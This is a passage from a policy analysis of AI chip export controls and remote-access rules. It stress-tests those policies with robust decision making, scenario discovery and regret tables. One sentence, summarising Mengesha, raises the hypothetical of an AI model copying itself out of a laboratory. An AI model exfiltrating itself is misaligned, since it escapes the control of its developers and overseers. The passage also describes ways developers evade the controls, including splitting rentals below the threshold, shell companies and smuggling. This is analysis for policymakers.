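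The table repeats the calculation for two rentals that Tan describes and for the 20,000 chips in the Malaysian application. It treats all the chips as B200s, although Tan identifies the first group only as leading-edge Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200.

| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 333 | 12 million | 1 | 10.6 years |
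| INF Tech, renting in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 | 18 months |
| Tencent, renting from a Japanese provider | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 | 12 weeks |
| The Malaysian application | 20,000 | 720 million | 60 | 9 weeks |

Tencent's $1.2 billion rental could therefore support serious training, while INF Tech's is better suited to adapting existing models. A cluster just below the threshold can't train or adapt models at the frontier today, though it can run finished models for customers. It will become more useful if the threshold doesn't change. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. After two years at that rate, the ten-year run would take about 16 months.

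The Malaysian company now needs a licence whoever its customers are. It also has to monitor its customers, because the data-centre control would apply as well if Chinese tenants rented more than 333 of the 20,000 chips (under 2 per cent). A nearby American-owned competitor would not need the country licence, but would still face the limit on Chinese tenants.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos people see online. BIS regards these as less of a threat. But they can run on the same chips as language models, so somebody has to check what a large Chinese customer such as ByteDance is doing with its rented machines.

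Chinese developers can also split their rentals. A company could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one. It could easily run a copy of a finished model at each site, though training a single model across all ten would be slow and awkward. Tan expects customers to hide their identities with shell companies and private networks, and notes that the US Government Accountability Office found BIS already stretched by checks on hardware exports.

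Chinese companies can probably still rent compute inside the United States, because a sale between American companies on American soil is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access more generally (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries anyway, because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home.

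The effect on what the US government learns is therefore ambiguous. BIS will learn from licence applications who wants computing power and how much. But cloud providers are technically able to see what their customers run, and US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. If Chinese developers move to chips in China, the agencies will lose this source of information, whose value is not public.

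The rule affected business almost immediately. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that customers and suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by 5 December. These effects might take longer to reverse than they took to appear. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity on contracts of five to seven years, and a customer who breaks one to sign with a Chinese supplier will not return as soon as the rule lapses. He reports an argument that Washington can therefore use the rule only once and should save it until Chinese AI is more threatening. "Only once" is slightly overstated, since BIS could suspend and reimpose the rule, but each repetition would give buyers another reason to leave.

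### Smuggling, renting, copying and retaliation

Smuggling brings the chips themselves into China. SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached the country total more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, that amounts to 750,000 to a million chips, possibly more than the licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Estimates of a hidden trade are uncertain, but there are also reports of specific cases. In late 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips that had come from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. American officials are also examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that made deals for a reported $12 billion of Nvidia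 chips. Johnson says some of these may have gone to China, while McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access.

Soon after the first export controls, iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Two larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, moved training of their newest language models to Singapore and Malaysia after Washington tightened controls in April 2025, TechSpot reports, citing the Financial Times. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. By March 2026 ByteDance was arranging access to a large Blackwell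 cluster through a Malaysian operator, Aolani, in a deal that TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) values at $2.5 billion.

Chip controls barely affect distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, because the copying itself requires no restricted hardware. Imitation can also save much of the research that produced the stronger model. DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with roughly equal performance, and CNAS says many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how through distillation or informal conversations. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown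 rivals* (2026), one American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced the November rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat is credible after the events of 2025. Tan puts China's share of world magnet manufacturing at 93 per cent, and American weapons makers depend on those magnets.

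### Chipmaking machines

Controls on chipmaking equipment limit what a rival can manufacture for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, BIS at the same time added 140 companies and other organisations to its blacklist and offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar rules. Those exemptions matter because a Chinese factory that was denied an American machine would otherwise turn to a Japanese or Dutch one.

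These controls take effect slowly because factories continue to run the machines they have, and the shortfall appears when they try to expand or make smaller circuits. CSIS reports that one manufacturer told investors it had stalled because it lacked "bottleneck equipment". The controls were meant to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller is better), yet in September 2023, eleven months after the first controls, Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. BIS could lift the restrictions in a day, but the Chinese toolmakers that grew while they were in force would remain. Officials learn little from the controls except what foreign suppliers tell them about orders.

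### Location checks and training reports

A location check could show whether an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a signed request and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

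Manufacturers might add such checks to new chips within months if the hardware already supports them. Adding them to chips already in use would take longer, because a smuggler has no reason to install the update. Governments could easily drop the requirement. The checks would have been useful against the smuggled chips at DeepSeek, but ByteDance's rented cluster would pass them because its chips are in Malaysia.

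Reporting duties require developers to tell the government about training runs above a set amount of computation. Several governments already have such thresholds in domestic law. Because the duties don't restrict training, officials can introduce them in months and repeal them easily. Their main benefit is early warning, particularly if progress speeds up inside laboratories before outsiders can see it. But foreign developers have no duty to report, and more efficient algorithms let a domestic developer reach the same capability with a training run below the threshold. A government would learn most if it asked about capabilities and research speed as well as computation.

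### Building more capacity

Governments can also add compute. CNAS argues that the United States has relied too heavily on restriction while permits and electricity limit what it can build at home. It also wants Washington to promote American AI abroad, and cites the 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year, 25 times the size of the Malaysian order. CNAS supports the partnership but wants safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

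Faster permits or loan guarantees can be in place within a year, but power lines and large generators take several more years and are hard to move once built. If demand for AI falls short, other customers may still buy the power, while specialised chips lose their value quickly. The government can also use public support to get better information. For example, a loan agreement could require a data centre to report its largest customers and admit inspectors, which would be much harder to demand after the money had been lent.

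Publicly funded compute is smaller in scale. A government buys or rents chips for universities, public bodies and safety researchers who could not otherwise afford them. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, took nearly two years from announcement to full operation. Renting is quicker and leaves the government owning less hardware if priorities change. Civil servants learn directly from the programme what a given number of chips can do, but they learn nothing from it about private or foreign clusters.

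### Do the controls slow China?

Chinese developers have flown hard drives to Kuala Lumpur and committed money to renting compute abroad. They would be unlikely to do this if the chips at home were good enough, so it is good evidence that the controls have hindered them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* is consistent with this, finding that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of compute. Tan adds that Chinese suppliers are too short of AI chips to export many.

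Evidence about the quality of Chinese AI is harder to interpret. In July 2025 CNAS expected the gap with the United States to widen as the controls took hold, but in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly outscored all but one American model. Benchmark scores don't show why Chinese developers have kept up. Compute may matter less than American officials think, which would be a reason to abandon the controls. Developers may also have got around the controls through rental, smuggling and distillation, which would be a reason to enforce them.

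China set up its main chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, so it would have built up its industry in any case. Critics who say the controls sped up its drive for self-sufficiency can point to Huawei's phone, James's account of domestic chips taking over the Chinese market, and the nearly $100 billion of state investment that CNAS reports. How much the controls contributed is uncertain, because nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without them. Tan warns that remote-access limits could push Beijing further toward self-sufficiency.

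The H200 episode is an imperfect test of the opposite policy, selling chips to China. If American controls were the main reason for China's drive for self-sufficiency, an offer of good American chips should have weakened it, but Beijing restricted the imports. The Institute for Security and Technology also sees no sign that H200 sales have changed China's plans. This was only one offer, and Chinese planners had good reason to doubt that the supply would last because Washington had reversed itself several times. Still, the episode suggests that selling chips to China can no longer make it much more dependent on the United States, and that refusing to sell now adds little to its drive for self-sufficiency.

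Neither Malaysia nor Brazil has committed itself to Chinese chips. Tan reports a concern that compliance costs will push foreign data centres towards Chinese suppliers, and that national technical standards could follow. China's shortage of exportable chips limits this danger for now, but the danger would grow under gradual adoption, where the competition lasts for decades.

Controls probably slow China in the short run and, to an unknown degree, strengthen its industry in the long run. Their value therefore depends on when compute matters most. If transformative AI arrives in four years, a two-year delay could be decisive, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2036 would matter little. If AI takes twenty years to spread, the stronger industry would matter more than the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the US government has never settled what the controls should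 ultimately achieve or how to measure their success. Analysts therefore have to choose an objective themselves before running any test.

Delay matters for the other policy options too. A power project that takes five years contributes nothing if AI transforms the economy in four, and new equipment controls might add little to the existing ones in that time. The last two columns of the table are judgements that assume officials act now.

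| Lever | Delay before it works | How easily reversed | Future where it does most good | Future where it does most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Days to impose, a year or more to bite | Rule in weeks; delivered chips and lost customers may never come back | Transformative AI, durable lead | Gradual adoption, as buyers settle on rival suppliers |
| Limits on remote access | Days for new business, 90 days for existing customers | Rule in weeks; long rental contracts slowly | Transformative AI, durable lead | Gradual adoption, as foreign data centres turn to Chinese chips |
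| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Years | Rule in weeks; rival toolmakers remain | Transformative AI, durable lead, if it arrives late enough | Gradual adoption, which gives China time to replace the machines |
| Location checks | Months for new chips, years for most chips in use | Easily | Transformative AI, durable lead; also useful in a fizzle that floods the resale market | Gradual adoption, if buyers come to distrust American chips |
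| Reporting of large training runs | Months | Easily | Fast progress, easy catch-up, where warning buys time for defences | Fizzle, though the cost is only paperwork |
| Public support for data centres and power | Two to five years or more | Hardly at all once built | Gradual adoption | Fizzle, if the buildings stand idle |
| Publicly funded compute | Months if rented, about two years if built | Easily if rented | Fast progress, easy catch-up, if researchers use it for defences | Fizzle, with a small loss |

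## Stress-testing compute policies with robust decision making

The last two columns of that table are judgements about whole policies, so a critic who disagrees with an entry can only offer her own. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts write down the smaller assumptions behind such judgements, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper 2022) describes the procedure for defence and foreign-policy officials. Before any simulation, officials and analysts agree on what they are deciding and what would count as success. The analysts then simulate the policies, find where each one fails, and show the officials what each policy gains and gives up. Somebody usually suggests a better policy at this stage, and the analysts test it in the same way.

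The simulation step is a form of exploratory modelling, in which analysts run a model under many sets of assumptions instead of once under their best guess.

### Framing the decision

RDM analysts sort the factors that matter into four groups, known by the letters XLRM. For chip diffusion the groups might look like this.

| Group | Contents for chip diffusion |
|---|---|
| External uncertainties (X) | China's chip output; speed of algorithmic progress; scale of smuggling; share of blocked compute that Chinese developers replace; how much they can copy without chips |
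| Policy levers (L) | Export licences; limits on remote access; location checks; controls on chipmaking machines; public spending on compute and defences |
| Relationships (R) | How the sources of a rival's compute add up; how compute turns into a lead; how buyers and governments respond to a refusal |
| Measures of success (M) | Lead in months; export revenue; foreign customers kept; damage from misuse; cost of enforcement |

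Whether a factor counts as an external uncertainty or a lever depends on who is deciding, as Popper notes. Washington has to treat China's subsidies for chip factories as an uncertainty, but Beijing can set them.

People argue most about the relationships. Popper imagines two former American ambassadors to the United Nations, John Bolton and Samantha Power, drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they disagree about what causes what. In chip policy, refusing a licence may not stop a rival from getting compute, because the rival can divert chips through third countries, rent compute or cluster weaker chips. The verification gap that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes extends to these routes, so the table must include the rate of leakage as an uncertainty.

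Analysts also need to choose measures of success carefully. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats export controls as a means to an end, and as half of a strategy that also requires expanding American and allied compute. On that view, officials should measure the compute gap with China rather than count blocked shipments. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that current controls do not protect this relative advantage.

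### A small model of the lead

The model below is illustrative and small enough to check by hand. It adds up a rival's compute from four sources and converts the total into a lead.

*Rival's compute = domestic production + licensed sales + smuggled chips + rented access*

*Lead in months = log2(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) × doubling time*

The doubling time is the number of months effective compute takes to double. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate and use equally good algorithms.

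An eightfold advantage in effective compute is three doublings, so the rival needs 18 months to reach the leader's present position if effective compute doubles every six months, and nine months if it doubles every three. Whether faster doubling leaves the leader worse off depends on what the lead is for. A government that wants time to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks loses nine months, but a general comparing the two sides' systems on a given day would still find them three doublings apart.

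Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, threefold to sixtyfold a year, corresponds to doubling times from about 7.6 months down to about 2, not counting any added hardware.

Suppose that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 12.5, of which 2 come from its own factories, 4 from licensed sales, 3 from smuggling and 3.5 from rental. The figures for licensed sales, smuggling and rental are invented, but the one for China's own factories has some support. The Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent as much.

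With a six-month doubling time, ending rentals would add 2.8 months to the 18-month lead, ending licensed sales would add 3.3 and stopping smuggling would add 2.4. Doing all three would add almost 16 months, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains, because the lead depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute and each channel matters more once the others are shut. Stopping smuggling after rentals and sales had ended, for example, would add 7.9 months rather than 2.4. An official who judged enforcement only by its current effect might therefore cut its budget just before it became more valuable. The formula also supports pairing restrictions with construction, as CSIS does, because doubling American compute would add six months, the same as halving China's.

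The model's inputs are poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing performance. An estimate scaled up from the recorded machines could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, which shifts the lead by one doubling time. The model also ignores how chips accumulate from year to year. The Institute for Security and Technology describes limits on remote access as a move towards managing both the accumulation and the use of compute over time, and a serious model would have to track both.

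### Running the policies

A simple way to test a conclusion is to push one assumption to its limit, as the Council on Foreign Relations does for Chinese production. It supposes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 (double the highest public estimate), two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would equal about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. This is a strong argument about China's domestic production in the next year or so, but it leaves out the other three sources of compute and the doubling time.

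RDM varies the uncertainties together. The test here uses three:

- The doubling time is 2, 3, 5 or 8 months.
- Domestic production is 2, 5 or 15 units. The highest value is far above the Council's figures and represents a later year in which the controls on chipmaking machines have failed.
- Chinese developers replace none, half or all of the compute that a policy blocks, whether from other foreign sources or at home.

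These values combine into 36 futures. A policy fails in a future if the American lead is shorter than the goal, which is 12 months in the first set of results and 6 in the second.

| Policy | Failures out of 36, 12-month goal | Failures out of 36, 6-month goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave all three foreign channels open | 21 | 9 |
| End rentals | 21 | 6 |
| End rentals and licensed sales | 19 | 5 |
| End rentals, licensed sales and smuggling | 18 | 5 |

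With the longer goal, ending rentals prevents no failures, and closing every channel prevents only three. These counts are not probabilities. A doubling time of 12 months would have made every policy look safer, and the method does not estimate how likely that doubling time is.

Published RDM studies use far more runs than this. Popper says analysts often choose the cases with a Latin hypercube, a sampling scheme that spreads them evenly across the range of each uncertainty.

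### Finding the conditions of failure

With the channels open and a 12-month goal, every run with a doubling time of three months or less fails. These runs account for 18 of the 21 failures, and the other three combine a five-month doubling time with high domestic production. This pattern is easy to see in 36 runs, but nobody could find one like it by eye in thousands of runs with a dozen uncertainties.

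*Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes scenario discovery as a way to identify the sets of future conditions that may lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that decision makers can hedge against them. A computer does the search, usually with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which looks for a "box", a range for one or more of the uncertainties within which failures are common.

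PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. For each uncertainty, it tries cutting away a thin slice of runs with either the lowest or the highest values. It makes the cut that most increases the concentration of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The analyst controls the size of the slices, according to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a modelling toolkit for transport planners. Thin slices make the algorithm "patient", because a single bad cut removes few runs. After PRIM finds one box, it can search the runs outside it for another.

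Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside a box, and density is the share of the runs inside it that are failures. Statisticians call these recall and precision, and *REDS* (2019), a paper on improving the search, treats them as the main targets of PRIM. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and PRIM finds a box containing 180 runs, of which 150 are failures. The box's coverage is 150 ÷ 200, or 75 per cent, and its density is 150 ÷ 180, or 83 per cent.

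The description of the box is the useful part for a chip regulator. It might cover the futures in which effective compute doubles in under four months and Chinese developers replace more than 60 per cent of what the policy blocks. The policy fails in five out of six runs inside the box, but in only 50 out of 820 runs, or about 6 per cent, outside it. The regulator would learn to track algorithmic progress and replacement closely, and that a long argument about Huawei's exact output would probably not change her decision. She would also know that a quarter of the failures have some other explanation. The density of 83 per cent describes the analyst's sample of futures, so to estimate the chance that the policy will fail, she would still need a view on how likely the futures in the box are.

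*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) notes that widening a box to catch more failures usually lowers its density. In an example from the EMA Workbench software manual, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, PRIM searched 882 runs containing 89 cases of interest. The first box was perfectly dense, since all 45 runs in it were cases of interest, but it covered only about half of the 89 cases and restricted six uncertainties at once. A regulator could hardly watch for six conditions occurring together, and might prefer a looser box with two conditions, even if some of its warnings were false.

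### Trade-offs and a second round

Once analysts understand the failures, they set out the tradeoffs between policies. In the small model, ending licensed sales as well as rentals meets the 12-month goal in two more of the 36 futures and the 6-month goal in one more. Officials can weigh that against the revenue, which for Nvidia was $2.4 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Popper recommends a chart that plots each policy's regret against the odds of the stressful scenario. Probabilities enter only at this stage, and each official can apply her own. In his illustration, one of four courses of action is rarely the best but is second best at most odds. He suspects that analysts who compared only two or three scenarios would have discarded it.

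The officials then revise the policy. Most of the failures in the table occur when effective compute doubles every two or three months, and closing channels does little to prevent them. At a two-month doubling time, a 12-month lead requires a 64-fold advantage. The 2 units China makes at home would exceed its share even if it received no foreign chips.

But the 12-month goal could also change. If the lead matters because the government needs a year to prepare its defences, it could try to prepare faster. Public compute for security researchers and early reports of large training runs might help. If such a programme cut the time needed to six months, failures would fall from 21 to 9 with every channel open, a much larger improvement than closing all the channels achieves under the original goal. Combining the programme with an end to rentals would leave 6 failures, and the stricter policies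 would prevent only one more failure. The programme's success is an assumption of the model, so a third round of testing would have to treat it as uncertain too.

### Rivals that react

A reservoir planner can test every design against the same list of rainfall patterns, because rain does not respond to the design. Using a fixed list to test chip policies means assuming that Chinese developers do nothing when a channel closes.

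Closing all three channels cuts failures under the 12-month goal from seven to four in the 12 futures where developers replace none of the lost compute. In the 12 futures where they replace half, the number of failures stays at seven. The lead grows in those seven futures, in one case from 9 months to about 11.4, but it never reaches 12. An analyst who had tested only the first group would have recommended the policy for a reduction in failures that disappears if developers replace half of what they lose.

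A fixed replacement share describes a rival's reaction only crudely. A better model gives the rival a budget, a goal and a rule for what to do when a source of compute closes. Developers might move to the cheapest remaining source within weeks, while their government expands domestic production over several years. In the base case, with a six-month doubling time, a US decision to end rentals would raise the lead from 18 months to 20.8 if developers replaced none of the lost compute, and to 19.3 if they replaced half. If the control also led Beijing to add 4 units of domestic production over five years, the lead would fall to 16.6 months, which is less than with no control. These numbers are invented, and the H200 episode suggests that Beijing's investment may respond only weakly to American sales, so the range for the investment response should include zero.

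Rivals also choose their goals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each decide whether to race for superintelligence or pause. They are more likely to race when the winner's advantage is large and when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Moderate uncertainty about that possibility makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side can be sure there is a race to win. Sullivan and Feldman likewise expect China's choice to depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. An American policy that assumes superintelligence is near could influence that judgement.

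Some modellers now use language models as the actors in such simulations. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a system that lets policy experts watch and steer a large population of simulated agents while the simulation runs. Such agents could react in ways that no programmer thought of. However, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) finds that leading language models play simplified AI development races with more extreme and less varied strategies than people do. A ministry that tested its export rules only against these models might prepare for an all-out race and fail to plan for a cautious or half-hearted rival.

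Reactions to a policy can also make the data less reliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that American controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive about their machines. A stricter policy may therefore leave the government less certain about whether the policy is working.

### Attempts to apply RDM to AI

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of compute policy, one that simulates specific chip rules in many possible futures, identifies the conditions under which they fail, and then revises them. There are several proposals and some work that resembles parts of the method.

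A two-article series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, introduced the tools to AI governance researchers. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, June 2026) proposed a shared software model that could generate tens of thousands of scenarios, perhaps with a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks. Drescher had seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance and knew of nobody working on it.

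Drescher uses an example involving chips to argue that a few written scenarios are not enough. China might blockade Taiwan to stop chip exports, blockade it to cut off the materials for making chips, or invade. TSMC's factories might be destroyed to prevent their capture, defended, seized intact, or left idle because the staff stay at home. That gives 12 combinations, before considering whether the US government has stockpiled chips or whether the Dutch government would help restrict exports of lithography machines. Drescher sees a major risk to the project in that think tanks may lack the capacity to adopt a new method. Experience in other fields supports this worry, since *WhatIf* reports that experts have often neglected decision-support tools that did not match the way they reason.

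Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends RDM for a related problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published policies that tie stricter safeguards to tests of what their models can do. Mengesha considers these policies good at controlling a single company's releases but weak at handling a failure that spreads across several organisations. For instance, they contain no plan for a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but cannot improve itself. He wants policy makers to test their plans against hundreds of futures, and he proposes a public registry of what each organisation would do. He argues for this approach but does not simulate any policy. An analysis of export licences would also need to include economic and military relationships that an analysis of company safety policies can leave out.

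Other groups test AI policy with people instead of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants in such exercises can make moves that no modeller would have programmed, but ten sessions cover very few futures. The Centre for Future Generations drew up its AI scenarios from its staff's knowledge and feedback from outside experts, so it chose the futures before anyone tested a policy. In scenario discovery, analysts test a policy first and then identify the futures in which it fails.

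### Thousands of runs of a wrong model

Critics of RDM can object that running a bad model thousands of times only produces thousands of bad answers. The small model is open to this objection because all 36 futures assume that a lead in compute is a lead in capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports this assumption with a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its score on standard benchmarks. But the correlation can be that high across models of widely different sizes even if one laboratory can match another with a third of the compute.

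Suppose instead that Chinese developers can reproduce any leading model within four months by distillation, whatever chips they have. Then the American lead can never exceed four months. Every policy fails in every future under both goals, and each cell in the results table becomes 36. More runs of the original model would not have revealed this, because none of them changed the relationship between compute and the lead.

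The defence of RDM is that its model runs are meant to expose assumptions, not make predictions. Popper adds that officials already rely on models when they argue about policy, but keep them in their heads. Somebody who says that fewer chips mean a longer lead is using the small model without the arithmetic. Once the model is written down, a colleague who believes in fast copying can point to the line she rejects, add her own version and see whether the ranking of policies changes. Popper suggests that analysts can do this without equations, by collecting explicit statements of cause and effect from diplomats and other specialists and testing the differences between them.

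This is a good answer if the colleague is in the room and the analysts run her version, but neither is guaranteed. Popper himself warns that people can use redundant data and extra model runs to crowd out other views. He also describes how the Pentagon negotiates an approved set of planning scenarios among the armed services. The negotiation takes so much effort that nobody wants to reopen the set, and people stop discussing the uncertainties it omits. An approved model of the compute lead could easily have the same effect.

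Planners also cannot assume that the forecasting models they might borrow are sound. Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models of AI progress, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Drescher points out that think tanks sharing one base model may all make the same mistake, whereas separate teams would have made different ones.

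A government that wanted to use RDM for export licences should therefore pay for at least two models, built by teams that disagree about how much compute matters. A policy doing well in both models is better evidence than more runs of either one. If the models rank the policies differently, officials will know that their choice depends on how easily rivals can copy, and can fund research on that question before commissioning more simulations.

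## Comparing policies by regret

Counting failures, as in the small model of the American lead, shows how often a policy misses its goal but not by how much, and it gives a policy no credit for the trade it preserves. Planners who want to know how much a wrong choice would cost use regret:

*R(policy, future) = best payoff available in that future − the policy's payoff*

If a policy scores 50 points in a future where the best policy would have scored 90, its regret there is 40. The best policy for that future has zero regret.

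### Four rules and one table

Suppose the US government is choosing between three policies. Under Tight controls, it refuses most foreign sales of advanced chips and most remote access to them. Under Open sales, it licenses nearly everything. Under the Adaptive policy, it allows sales in stages, inspects the chips, and tightens the terms if AI progress accelerates or chips go missing.

The table shows each policy's score in three futures, with regrets in brackets. The "fast" future merges the two fast futures from the earlier list, easy catch-up and durable lead. Each score combines security, trade and goodwill. The scores here are invented, but in a real study they would come from simulations.

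| Policy | Fizzle | Gradual | Fast | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight controls | 50 (40) | 55 (30) | 80 (0) | 50 | 40 |
| Open sales | 90 (0) | 85 (0) | 10 (70) | 10 | 70 |
| Adaptive | 80 (10) | 78 (7) | 45 (35) | 45 | 35 |

Four common rules lead to different choices:

- **Maximin** means choosing the policy with the best worst payoff. That is Tight, which never scores below 50.
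- **Minimax regret** means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That is Adaptive, at 35.
- **Expected value** means weighting each payoff by the probability of its future. If the three futures are equally likely, Adaptive averages 67.7 and the other two 61.7 each.
- **Satisficing** means setting a minimum standard and choosing the policy that meets it in the most futures. With a minimum of 50, Tight passes in all three futures and the others in two. With a minimum of 80, Open passes in two and the others in one. Adaptive often ties for first place, but no minimum puts it there alone.

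An official who announces that she wants a "robust" policy has therefore not yet said which one she wants.

### Where regret comes from

In *Foundations of Statistics*, the American statistician Savage (1972) defined the same quantity but called it "loss", because he found "regret" too "charged with emotion". He was improving on the work of Abraham Wald, who had judged actions by their worst outcomes. Savage called Wald's approach "ultra-pessimistic" in a 1951 passage that appears in lecture slides from cemmap, a British econometrics research centre.

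His example was a man with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder loses him 1 point whether or not the old one is sound. Using the old one loses him 10 points if it is defective and gains him 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, he buys the new one.

He could also have the ladder inspected for free, but the inspection is wrong one time in twenty. If he relies on it and the ladder is defective, he loses 1.45 points on average, which is worse than the certain loss of 1 from replacing the ladder. Under maximin he therefore replaces it even after it passes. Comparing regret leads to a more sensible choice, because replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, while following the inspection has an average regret of at most 0.45. Chip policy also relies on inspections and warnings, so a rule that can make them worthless is a poor starting point.

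Minimax regret ignores how likely each future is. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, he would toss a coin to choose a side, although most people would have gladly bet against obsolescence. Similarly, an official who gave the fast future one chance in a thousand would still choose Adaptive under minimax regret, even though Open sales would do better on average. If she deleted the fast column as too unlikely to matter, Open sales would have no regret. Choosing which futures to include in the table is therefore partly a judgment about how probable they are.

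Savage defended the rule only as a rule of thumb. He thought it reasonable when the largest possible regret was small compared with the regrets of other serious options. The chip table hardly meets that condition, since Adaptive's 35 is not far below Tight's 40. He also observed that when the largest regret is small, it is usually because information is easy to obtain. By 1961 he had given up hope that the rule could serve as a general foundation for statistics.

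He also allowed people to choose by lottery. If the government picked Tight with 38 per cent probability and Adaptive otherwise, its largest expected regret would fall to about 21.5. No government would set its export rules by lottery, but it could apply the tight terms to some buyers and the adaptive terms to the rest. This would reduce regret by a similar amount if the payoffs grew in proportion to the sales covered, which is doubtful because a single large cluster may matter more than many small ones.

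### Advisers who disagree about the odds

Let *p* be the probability of the fast future, and split the remaining probability equally between fizzle and gradual adoption. The expected payoffs are then:

- Tight: 52.5 + 27.5*p*
- Open: 87.5 − 77.5*p*
- Adaptive: 79 − 34*p*

Open is best when *p* is below about 0.20, Adaptive from there to about 0.43, and Tight above that. These thresholds depend only slightly on the equal split of the remaining probability between fizzle and gradual adoption. They would be 0.22 and 0.46 if all of it went to fizzle, and 0.17 and 0.40 if all of it went to gradual adoption.

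Without the Adaptive policy, the choice between Open and Tight depends on whether *p* is above or below one third. As with the staged sale in the Malaysian example, advisers who disagree about that can still agree on Adaptive, provided they all put *p* between 20 and 43 per cent.

Published forecasts don't fit inside that band. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a roughly 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The chance within the life of today's chips would be lower still, which favours Open sales. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI meeting a more demanding definition would arrive before 2028, which favours Adaptive or Tight. Neither forecast exactly matches the "fast" column, but people who trust different forecasters could sensibly want any of the three policies.

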